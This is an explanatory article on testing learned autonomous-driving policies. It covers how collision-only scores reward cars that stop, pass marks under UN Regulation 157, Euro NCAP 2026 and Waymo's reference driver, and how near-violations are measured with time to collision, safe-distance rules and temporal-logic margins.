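If only collisions counted, InterFuser would rank last in the lane-change tests of the four end-to-end policies, even though it was the only one that changed lanes. It had 119 accidents in 730 tests. MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive had none, but they never changed lanes, even when the nearest approaching vehicle was hundreds of metres away.

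Transfuser and LMDrive failed to move for different reasons. Transfuser could not change lanes when a stopped vehicle was less than 45 m ahead in its lane, and the test placed one closer than that. LMDrive failed to change lanes even on an empty road.

Even a score that rewards progress can favour a car that stops early, which is why the CARLA Leaderboard changed its formula. Suppose a car hits two vehicles in each half of a route. The old formula, which multiplies the penalties together, gives it 18 if it stops halfway and 13 if it finishes. The newer formula gives it 21 if it stops halfway and 26 if it finishes. *PlanT 2.0* avoids the problem on CARLA's long validation routes by reporting a normalised score that does not fall merely because the car drives further.

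A benchmark that counts collisions per kilometre can still give a better score to a policy that drives slowly and finishes fewer routes. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a system that adjusts a policy's planned path, with and without the part that rewards progress. Without that part, the average speed fell from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s and the number of completed routes fell from 22 to 15 out of 36. Collisions per kilometre also fell, so this version would have scored better on that rate alone.

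Some benchmarks therefore measure progress or speed as well as safety:

- *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) includes a progress check that a car fails if it covers less than 20% of the expert driver's route. This catches a car that hardly moves, but not one that stops a quarter of the way along.
- Bench2Drive compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. It reports the result separately, so a slow car can still have a high driving score.
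- *DriveHierarchy* multiplies route completion by safety and efficiency. A car that finishes safely with an efficiency of 0.5 scores 50 out of 100.

### When stopping is the right response

To judge a stop fairly, a tester has to know whether the car could have continued safely. Otherwise, a criterion that always rewards progress would fail a car for stopping at a wall. At a junction, the tester can use the gap formula to check. If the car needs a gap of 30 m, it is right to wait when the approaching vehicle is 20 m away, but too cautious if it keeps waiting when the gap is 60 m and the road beyond is clear.

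Whether a run should pass also depends on what the car can do. Transfuser stopped in every traffic-light test, in which the light turned yellow as the car approached. The car had 5 seconds to reach and cross a junction 20 m wide, and its top speed was 4 m/s. Crossing alone would have taken all 5 seconds, so stopping was the only safe choice. Li and colleagues give this explanation in their study of the four end-to-end policies, but their later study of eight systems lists the same behaviour as a failure to make progress. If there is a fault, it is the low top speed, not the decision to stop.

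The car also has to stop in a suitable place. It needs enough room to brake before the junction, and the team's rules forbid stopping inside it, where the car would block other traffic. The car can also stop too early. On longer CARLA routes, InterFuser often stopped well short of a red light and waited through several signal changes until it ran out of time.

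## Pass marks set by regulators, consumer testers and developers

In most benchmarks, a run fails if the car causes a collision. Regulators need a more careful rule that defines which crashes a vehicle should have avoided, because no driver could stop for a car that swerves in two metres ahead.

The United Nations, the consumer organisation Euro NCAP and the robotaxi company Waymo each set the pass mark differently. The UN and Euro NCAP standards apply to whole vehicles, while Waymo tests its driving software in simulation. None of their pass marks depends on whether the system uses a learned policy.

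### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These systems take over the driving on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The regulation originally limited them to 60 km/h but now allows up to 130 km/h.

An approved system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex describes two models of a competent and careful human driver to help decide which collisions are preventable. If the model driver would have avoided a collision, the system should avoid it too.

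The first model can only brake. When another car cuts in, the model driver ignores the first 0.375 m of sideways movement, because cars normally wander that much within a lane. The driver then reacts if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

Suppose the test car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a car doing a steady 19 m/s moves into its lane. The gap between them closes at 6 m/s until the test car brakes.

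| What the model driver does | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the risk | 0.4 s | 2.4 m |
| Gets ready to brake | 0.75 s | 4.5 m |
| Increases braking to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 s | 3.1 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.5 s | 0.9 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | about 11 m |

If the gap is 11.5 m when the other car passes the 0.375 m mark, the model driver just avoids a crash, so a crash from that gap counts as preventable. At 10 m, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of just under 4 m/s, so a crash counts as unpreventable.

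The main text of the regulation also contains a simpler rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by steady braking at 6 m/s². The rule measures the time to collision later than the model does, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

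In the example, the limit is 6/12 + 0.35 = 0.85 seconds, or a gap of 5.1 m. If the other car takes 0.72 seconds to get from the 0.375 m mark to this later point, the model driver needs a gap of 6.6 m there. With a gap of 6 m, the system would therefore have to avoid a crash that the model driver could not. The United Nations expects this in some cases, noting that a system may be able to prevent crashes that are unpreventable by human standards.

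In simulations of 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in, both models behaved rather differently from the real drivers, and one generally braked later. A model that brakes late makes the test easier to pass, because more crashes count as unpreventable.

The driver models seem to have stayed the same since the 130 km/h version took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a list of amendments that runs to 2025, summarises four later supplements on matters such as data records and lane changes, and none of the summaries mentions the models.

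### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also pass audits of how they manage safety, show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, and monitor their vehicles on the road.

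Regulation 185, the version of the rules for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to those countries on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

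The new rules give no single formula for defining a preventable crash. In a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely less on strict pass-fail tests than on monitoring and the manufacturer's safety case, a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply the idea of a competent and careful driver if they explain their choice.

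This flexibility suits city driving, which is too varied for a few formulas to cover. But two manufacturers could use different reference drivers, and then their passes would not be equivalent.

The rules may also need changes for end-to-end policies. In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of the problems these policies raise, including the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The proposal could lead to requirements specific to end-to-end systems.

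### Small variations in Euro NCAP's tests

Euro NCAP gives new cars safety ratings for consumers. Its crash-avoidance tests cover features that assist a human driver, such as automatic emergency braking and lane support. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that manufacturers can tune a car to a few fixed tests without making it equally safe in slightly different situations. The 2026 tests address this in two ways.

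The first change is a wider range of speeds and impact points. In the test where the car ahead brakes, Euro NCAP used to run four cases, all with the same pair of speeds and impact point. The new version has 11 speed combinations and seven impact points. Euro NCAP divides the cases into a Standard Range and a harder Extended Range, which includes higher speeds and smaller overlaps between the vehicles.

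The second is a set of "robustness layers", which are small changes to an otherwise standard test.

| Type of layer | What changes | Main evidence | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and control | The driver's input, or the other road user's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading | Track tests by Euro NCAP | At least as good as the predicted result |
| Perception | The other road user's type or appearance, weather, darkness, sun or headlamp glare, roadside clutter, or objects blocking the view | The manufacturer's own data | The function still works, though some loss of performance is acceptable |

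A working draft of the test plan makes modest changes, moving a crossing car up to 0.5 m sideways and turning a crossing pedestrian's path by up to 20°.

For the decision and control layers, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform. Euro NCAP then picks some Standard Range tests at random to check the prediction, and applies one randomly chosen layer to those tests in each scenario. If the result is worse than the prediction for the closest standard test, the car fails that layer for the scenario, and Euro NCAP runs the remaining checks without that layer.

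This is a limited-drop criterion with a limit of zero. If the manufacturer predicts that the car will only slow down before hitting the target, the car can pass the layer by doing just that. To avoid rewarding consistently poor performance, Euro NCAP gives these points only in scenarios where the car has at least half of the Standard Range points.

Testing one layer per scenario keeps the number of runs manageable but can miss a weakness. If a car has trouble with only one of the five decision and control layers, and the layer to test is drawn at random from all five, each scenario has a one-in-five chance of revealing the problem.

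For frontal collisions and lane departures, about 80% of the points come from the Standard Range, 10% from the Extended Range and 10% from the robustness layers. A car that fails every layer could still score about 90%. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can get a good rating, and expect later versions to give the layers more weight. Low-speed tests have wider ranges but will not include robustness layers until 2029 at the earliest.

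In early trials, some cars that scored well in the ordinary tests reacted much less effectively when traffic cones stood beside their path or an object partly hid a pedestrian. Euro NCAP relies mainly on manufacturers' data for small changes like these, and Palao and colleagues say this part of the assessment is not fully independent.

### Waymo's attentive reference driver

Waymo tests its software against simulated emergencies that other road users cause, such as a driver running a red light. This is one of several methods it uses to decide whether a vehicle is ready to drive without a person at the wheel. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already compared the software with a simulated human, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains the method in detail.

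The scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own driving records and its engineers' knowledge of the system. Staff act out many of these scenarios on a closed track and record the sensor data. Engineers can then change the speeds or positions of the other road users to make the situation more urgent. They create scenarios entirely in simulation when a track test would be too dangerous or impractical.

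For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. To look for gaps, the team reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these collisions, so the team added more scenarios. Nearly half of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways.

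The reference driver is sober and always watching the danger. Waymo calls this model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". No real driver is this attentive all the time. The model's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds:

response time = intercept + slope × time the event takes to unfold

Waymo fitted the model to data from real drivers. A smaller intercept makes the simulated driver react faster and the test harder, and Waymo uses a smaller one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best outcome, whereas a real driver would have to choose without knowing which would work.

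In reconstructions of fatal crashes that another road user started, the reference driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, which is some evidence that the standard is demanding.

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child pedestrian, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

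The software can pass a group without matching the reference driver in every scenario. If the reference driver crashes in 20 of a group's 200 scenarios and the software crashes in 18, the software passes, even if the reference driver avoids a crash in six of those 18. Scoring by group does prevent good results with cars from making up for poor results with cyclists.

The simulation was fairly repeatable. When Waymo ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, collision results within a group usually varied by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios. Waymo also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track, using dummies as pedestrians and cyclists, to check that the simulator did not underestimate collisions.

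The software met the pass mark, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the number of collisions in each group, so outsiders cannot tell by what margin. Waymo itself chose the scenarios and the reference driver's response time. The test leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo assesses separately. It also does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so it cannot provide a crash rate.

### What happens to a near-violation

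The three pass marks treat crashes and close calls differently. A near-violation is a moment when the car almost breaks a safety limit.

| | UN Regulation 157 | Euro NCAP 2026 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard | No preventable collision | Points for avoiding or softening collisions, with some for steady performance | Results at least equal to the reference driver's in each group |
| One avoidable crash | Breaks the rule | Costs points | Can still pass |
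| Near-violation | No weight in the collision rule | No separate weight | No weight in the score |

Under all three standards, a car that stops 10 cm from another vehicle has avoided the collision, just like one that stops 3 m away.

Regulation 157 has a separate rule for one safety margin, the following distance, so a car can break the regulation without crashing. At 50 km/h, it must normally stay at least 20.8 m behind the vehicle ahead. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the system may restore the distance gradually.

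Euro NCAP's layers can reveal a small margin indirectly. A car that barely stops in time in the standard test may collide when the target moves slightly faster, and so lose points. But if the car barely stops in both tests, its result doesn't worsen and the small margin goes undetected.

Counting only collisions made a more cautious version of Waymo's software look worse than an older one. In one group of simulated pedestrian scenarios, the older version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The newer version braked earlier and harder but had more collisions, presumably because the slower car was still in the pedestrian's path. Engineers who reviewed the runs judged the new behaviour more conservative and kept it, since the group of scenarios still met the pass mark.

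Near-violations may matter more in monitoring under the new UN rules. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a paper on safety indicators that treats near misses as early warnings. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the researchers tested possible indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These scores do not measure how well either indicator separates near misses from crashes.

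## How near-violations are defined and measured

To count near-violations, a tester needs a safety measure, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and two limits. Passing the failure limit is a violation. The car reaches the warning limit earlier, while it still has some margin. A near-violation is a moment when the measure is past the warning limit but not the failure limit.

### Two limits and a log entry

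*AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) applies two limits to the time to collision, which is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and course. It calls a situation a near miss below 1.0 second and unsafe below 0.5 seconds. A definition can also use a different measure for each limit, such as a collision for failure and a short time to collision for the warning.

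Suppose a test car travelling at 10 m/s comes up behind a car doing a steady 5 m/s. After 0.6 seconds, the test car brakes at 5 m/s² until the speeds match.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 9.0 m | 5 m/s | 1.80 s |
| 0.2 s | 8.0 m | 5 m/s | 1.60 s |
| 0.4 s | 7.0 m | 5 m/s | 1.40 s |
| 0.6 s | 6.0 m | 5 m/s | 1.20 s |
| 0.8 s | 5.1 m | 4 m/s | 1.28 s |
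| 1.0 s | 4.4 m | 3 m/s | 1.47 s |
| 1.2 s | 3.9 m | 2 m/s | 1.95 s |
| 1.4 s | 3.6 m | 1 m/s | 3.60 s |
| 1.6 s | 3.5 m | 0 m/s | None |

With a warning limit of 1.5 seconds and a failure limit of 0.5 seconds, the run passes with one near-violation. A useful log entry would include the other vehicle's identity, both limits, the lowest value (1.2 seconds, at 0.6 seconds into the run), and how long the value stayed below the warning limit (about 0.7 seconds).

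A single label for the whole run can omit how close the car came to a violation. Ferrag and colleagues compute the lowest time to collision, but they label each run "unsafe", "safe goal", "safe stop" or "inefficient". A run in which the car comes within 0.7 seconds of a collision, then stops at a red light and crosses on green, gets the label "safe goal".

### Distance, time and braking

Engineers call these quantities surrogate safety measures because they stand in for crashes, which are too rare to count in most tests. The name doesn't imply that they predict crashes well. The table gives the values of five of them at the moment in the example when the gap is 6 m.

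| Measure | Formula | Value | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Gap between the vehicles | 6 m | Speed |
| Time to collision | Gap / closing speed | 1.2 s | Vehicles not on a collision course |
| Post-encroachment time | Time the second road user enters the shared area − time the first leaves it | Does not apply | Conflicts in which one road user stops short |
| Required braking | Closing speed² / (2 × gap) | 2.1 m/s² | Reaction time and steering |
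| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Actual gap compared with a calculated safe distance | 12.8 m too short | Road surface, slopes and perception errors |

The smallest distance during a run does not account for speed, so passing a cyclist at a distance of 50 cm gives the same value at walking pace as at 50 km/h. In the example, the gap is smallest at 1.6 seconds, when the cars have stopped getting closer, but the time to collision is lowest one second earlier.

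Time to collision has the opposite weakness. If two cars drive 1 m apart at exactly 30 m/s, it is undefined, although the rear car would almost certainly hit the front one if the front one braked. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) studied 199 lane changes into a space between two other cars on a Californian motorway. In 188 of them, the car changing lanes was on a collision course with only one of the other two, so its time to collision with the other was undefined. The paper instead used the inverse, closing speed divided by gap, which is zero when the speeds match.

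Time to collision can also miss close passes at junctions. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, point out that if a program treats vehicles as points, it will hardly ever predict that two crossing vehicles reach the same point at the same instant. The time to collision is then infinite even when the vehicles are about to pass very close to each other. One remedy is to predict the smallest distance between them and the time until they reach it. Westhofen and colleagues advise using several measures together at urban junctions.

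Post-encroachment time suits crossing paths. If a pedestrian leaves the car's path at 4.0 seconds and the car reaches that spot at 4.8 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. A tester can calculate it without prediction, but only after the car has reached the spot. If the car instead brakes hard and stops just short of the pedestrian's path, the post-encroachment time is undefined, even though this event may have been more dangerous.

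Required braking is the steady deceleration that would just avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead kept its speed. The brake threat number is required braking divided by the strongest braking available. In the example, required braking is 2.1 m/s², so a dry road that allows 8 m/s² gives 2.1 / 8 = 0.26. Ice that allows only 2 m/s² gives 1.04, and at 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. The formula for required braking can differ between papers. The version in Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal omits the factor of 2, so it would give 4.2 m/s² for the same moment.

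### Safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The measures above mostly assume that the vehicle ahead carries on as it is. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules that Corso and colleagues used to assign blame for crashes, assumes that it may brake hard at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the safe distance behind another car as

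safe distance = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a while it responds and then brakes by at least b, and that the front car brakes by at most B.

Take ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². When the gap in the example is 6 m, the safe distance is

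5 + 0.25 + 15.1 − 1.6 = 18.8 m

At 1.6 seconds, both cars are travelling at 5 m/s, so the gap between them is not closing and time to collision is undefined. But the gap is only 3.5 m and the safe distance is 5.7 m, so the situation is still dangerous by the safe-distance measure.

A rear car at an unsafe distance breaks the rules only if it fails to respond properly, since another driver may have caused the unsafe distance by cutting in. A proper response here means braking by at least b once the response time is over and continuing until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, provided the car ahead never reverses or brakes harder than B. A tester can therefore separate close calls that the policy handled correctly from those in which it responded too late. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring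 Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) applies the rules this way, checking only the test car and leaving the other vehicles' behavior almost unrestricted.

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed values. With a response time of 1 second instead of 0.5, it rises from 18.8 to 27.4 m in the example. For two cars at 30 m/s, the original values give 79 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 135 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. Westhofen and colleagues write that the rules do not cover some cases involving slopes, changing road surfaces and uncertain perception.

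### One moment, several verdicts

A 6 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives 1.2 seconds to collision. This counts as a near-violation if the warning limit is 1.5 seconds, but not if it is 1.0 second. It also does not count if the warning is set at 3 m/s² of required braking, although the distance is unsafe under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

The choice of limit can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose two policies each drive five runs, with these lowest times to collision:

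- **Policy A:** 0.8, 0.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0 seconds
- **Policy B:** 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 3.0 and 3.0 seconds

With a limit of 1.0 second, A has two near-violations and B has none. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, A still has two but B has three. Publishing the lowest value from every run would let readers apply their own limit.

Time to collision also depends on how it is calculated. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual calculation, which covers movement along one line, with one that models movement in three dimensions. The usual calculation could be off by about 20% for values below 1.5 seconds and by 300% for larger ones. With a 20% error, the 1.2 seconds in the example could be anywhere between 0.96 and 1.44 seconds, so it could fall on either side of the 1.0 second limit.

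### Turning a written rule into a margin

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "for the first 30 seconds, the speed always stays below 120 km/h". Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, explain how to give such a rule a number, called its robustness:

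- For "x is at least c", the margin is x − c. For "x is at most c", it is c − x.
- For "A and B", take the smaller of the two margins. For "A or B", take the larger.
- For "always A", take the smallest margin over the whole period. For "eventually A", take the largest.

A positive result means that the run kept the rule, and a negative result means that it broke the rule. The size of the result shows by how much. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a result of zero as inconclusive.

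The example uses the rule "always, the gap is at least 2 m and the time to collision is at least 1 second". The table shows the margin at five moments. Of these, the margin is smallest at 0.6 seconds.

| Time | Gap − 2 | Time to collision − 1 | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 s | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 s | 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 s | 2.4 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
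| 1.6 s | 1.5 | Infinite | 1.5 |

The smallest value in the last column is 0.20, so the run satisfies the rule by a narrow margin. If the rule required 1.5 seconds instead of 1, the margin at 0.6 seconds would be −0.30 and the run would violate it. A tester can therefore write each rule twice, once with the failure limit and once with the warning limit. A near-violation is a run whose smallest margin is positive under the failure limit and negative under the warning limit.

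### Metres against seconds

The last column of the table mixes units, because 0.20 is in seconds and 1.5 is in metres. With the gap in kilometres, the smallest gap margin would be 0.0015, and the drive's robustness would fall from 0.20 to 0.0015. Changing the units never turns a pass into a failure, but it can make the size of the margin meaningless. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. In their example, a rule combines engine speed, which is in the thousands of revolutions per minute, with road speed, which is in the tens of km/h, and the larger numbers hide the smaller ones.

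One solution is to rescale each margin by its own two limits:

scaled margin = (value − failure limit) / (warning limit − failure limit)

Near-violations can be scored on a scale from 0 at the failure limit to 1 at the warning limit. A lowest time to collision of 1.2 seconds scores 0.7 with limits of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, and a smallest gap of 3.5 m also scores 0.7 with limits of 0 and 5 m. Equal scores don't prove equal danger, because the scores depend on the chosen limits. With a warning limit of 4 m, the same gap would score 0.88. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the numbers by having their search program work on one part of a rule at a time.

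Some margins also stop changing while the danger is still growing. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a car has left the road by the area of the car outside it. Once the whole car is off the road, that area stays the same however far the car goes, so *ScenicRules* adds a term for distance.

### How long the danger lasted

The robustness of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment. If the test car's time to collision fell to 1.2 seconds five times in stop-and-go traffic, its lowest value would be the same as if that had happened once.

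Westhofen and colleagues describe two measures that include duration. The first is the total time the value spends below the warning limit. In the example, this is 0.7 seconds for one approach and 3.6 seconds for five. The second adds up how far the value is below the limit over that time. This is 0.13 for one approach and 0.64 for five.

Adding up shortfalls instead of taking the worst one can change which drive looks better. Suppose the warning limit is a clearance of 1 m. One car comes within 0.4 m of another vehicle for one time step, and a second car stays 0.8 m away for five steps. The worst shortfall is 0.6 m for the first car and 0.2 m for the second, but the totals are 0.6 m and 1.0 m. Chang and colleagues use the worst shortfall by default and offer the total as an alternative. Reporting both would show whether a policy has rare, severe close calls or frequent mild ones.

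Averaging the margin over time can hide a violation. If the time to collision is 3 seconds above the limit for nine seconds and 0.3 seconds below it for one, the average margin is still 2.67 seconds. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) keeps positive and negative margins separate so that they can't offset each other.

### Sampling rate

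A program records values only at certain moments, so its log can miss a near-violation. If the example log had one entry per second, starting at 0.0 seconds, its lowest time to collision would be 1.47 seconds, below a warning limit of 1.5 seconds. If it started at 0.2 seconds, the lowest value would be 1.60 seconds and the log would not show a near-violation.

AgentDrive records a value every 0.1 seconds. When a car approaches at a steady speed, the time to collision falls by 0.1 seconds between entries, so the lowest logged value is close to the true minimum. Distances between crossing vehicles change faster. A car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in 0.1 seconds, so a miss by a few centimetres can appear much wider in the log. Testers can check for this error by rerunning a few close calls with shorter steps.

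### The true scene and the policy's view

Testers can calculate a margin from the simulator's exact positions and speeds or from the policy's imperfect estimates of them. Suppose the true gap is 6 m and the true closing speed is 5 m/s, but the policy's detector estimates 7.2 m and 4.5 m/s. The true time to collision is 1.2 seconds, and the estimated one is 1.6 seconds. If a time to collision below 1.5 seconds counts as a near-violation, testers will find this one only if they use the true values.

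Testers should use the true scene to decide how close the car came to a crash. Comparing the true scene with the perceived one helps to find the cause. If the true margin was small and the perceived one large, the perception system probably gave the planner wrong information. If both were small, the planner had the information it needed and still drove too close. If only the perceived margin was small, the car may have braked for a danger that did not exist.

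Noise also tends to make the lowest measured value lower than the true one. Suppose a car waits exactly 3.5 m behind another for ten seconds, and its sensor takes ten readings a second with independent errors of typically 0.3 m. The lowest of the 100 readings will be about 2.75 m. More frequent readings would lower it further, so a higher sampling rate, though helpful when positions are exact, can create false near-violations when they are noisy.

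Comparing the perceived gap with the true gap is harder for an end-to-end policy that does not report objects, because testers cannot read a perceived gap from its output. On a real road, testers also do not know the true gap, so they need a more accurate reference, such as object positions worked out after the drive.

### Reading danger from a planner's constraints

All of these measures describe positions and speeds, but the danger also depends on whether the car has a way out. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, August 2026) tested a measure that takes this into account. The paper's planner, which is not a learned policy, solves an optimisation problem at every step to find the best plan that keeps a set distance from each obstacle.

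The solution includes a multiplier for each safety constraint, which measures how much better the plan could be if that constraint were slightly looser. If the road is clear, loosening the constraint changes nothing and the multiplier is zero. If the planner has to brake hard to avoid a car, the multiplier is large. Dual stress is a weighted sum of the multipliers over the next 22 steps, or 1.1 seconds.

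The clearest result comes from six pairs of simulated runs in which a car cut in front of the test car. Within each pair, that car moved identically relative to the test car, but the neighbouring lane was open in one run and blocked in the other. Stress stayed at 0 with the lane open and reached about 14 with it blocked. Time to collision with the car cutting in would have been the same in both runs.

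The team also simulated 2,000 scenarios in which six cars crossed the path of a one-tenth-scale test car. They compared a stress alarm with 15 alarms that used predicted distance, time to collision or required braking. Braking early enough could have prevented 309 collisions. For these, the table shows which alarms sounded at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could still have prevented the crash.

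| Alarm in time | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | 128 |
| Stress only | 85 |
| Distance, time or braking only | 18 |
| Neither | 78 |

Stress gave a timely warning of 69% of these collisions, compared with 47% for the other 15 alarms together. When the team reran the 85 stress-only cases with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the car avoided 82 of the collisions. They did not test braking at other times for comparison.

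The advantage depended on good observations. With delayed, noisy and missing measurements combined, stress alone caught 181 collisions and the other alarms alone caught 308. Stress also needs about a second of observation to build up. At a junction with a blocked view, it gave no early warning of vehicles crossing faster than about 2 m/s, while the other alarms sounded about 4 seconds ahead.

A neural network that outputs a path directly has no such constraints or multipliers. A tester could run a planner that has them on the scenes a learned policy encounters, but the stress would measure how hard each scene was for that planner. The policy might find an escape that the planner misses, or fail to use one that the planner finds easily.

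## What a pass with a near-violation does and does not show

Suppose a test car pulls out of a side road at 5 m/s, 20 m ahead of a van doing 15 m/s. The test car accelerates at 2 m/s². After one second the van starts braking at 2 m/s². By the time their speeds match, the gap has shrunk to 3 m and the time to collision has fallen as low as 1.2 seconds. If the warning limit is 1.5 seconds and only a collision counts as a violation, the car passes with one near-violation.

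### Five readings of the same run

At least five explanations fit this log, and several of them can be true together.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The policy recovered well | It accelerates harder when the van is closer, and stays clear of the van in many varied runs |
| It was lucky | Small changes in timing or position lead to collisions |
| The van prevented the crash | The car collides when the van keeps its speed |
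| The test was close to impossible | No available manoeuvre leaves a much larger margin |
| The measurement was wrong | Exact positions or a second measure give a different margin |

In this example, the van would have hit the test car after 2.8 seconds if it had kept its speed, so the van's braking prevented the crash. The test was not close to impossible, because the car could have waited for the van to pass. The car could also have accelerated at more than 2.5 m/s² and stayed clear even if the van had not braked. It is harder to judge from one run how much the pass depended on luck. If the van had started just over 3 m closer, the same braking would not have been enough, but the log does not record how often the van starts that close.

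Testers often check whether a situation is impossible by giving it to a second driver, for example to screen out unavoidable crashes. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found a case in which this check would mislead. They placed a vending machine at the edge of a lane in CARLA, always leaving at least 2.32 m for a car 1.84 m wide. The rule-based expert driver hit the machine in all 36 of its runs, which would suggest that the gap was impassable. But HiP-AD, a learned policy, passed cleanly in 20 of 36, confirming what the measured free space had indicated, that a car could get through.

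The same experiments show how a measurement can miss a contact. Three policies made a total of 42 clean passes through a corridor between street barriers and a vending machine. In 15 of these, the car cleared a barrier by less than 13 cm, the space that Bulat and colleagues allow for a door mirror. These runs still earned driving scores of 86 to 97. On a real car, a mirror might have struck the barrier in some of them.

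### Two policies and one near-violation

A near-violation can count for or against a policy, depending on how many other runs there were. Take two invented policies with these results per run:

| | Clean | Near-violation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Policy B | 76% | 20% | 4% |

A tester sees one run with a near-violation and does not know which policy was driving. Policy B produces such runs four times as often as policy A, so this run is evidence for B over A, with a likelihood ratio of four to one.

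Now suppose the tester sees 20 runs, of which exactly one has a near-violation and the rest are clean. The near-violation could be any of the 20, so the chances are

A: 20 × 0.05 × 0.949¹⁹ = 37.0%

B: 20 × 0.20 × 0.76¹⁹ = 2.2%

Even with the same near-violation included, the record now favours A by about 17 to one. Each clean run multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.949 / 0.76, or about 1.25, so six or seven clean runs cancel out the near-violation.

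| Total runs, one with a near-violation | What the record favours |
|---|---|
| 1 | B, by 4 to 1 |
| 7 | Neither, roughly |
| 10 | A, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 20 | A, by 17 to 1 |

Readers therefore can't interpret a published close call unless the developer also reports the number of runs. Publishing only selected runs misleads them in a similar way. If the developer of B makes 20 runs and shows only the clean ones, B will look like A.

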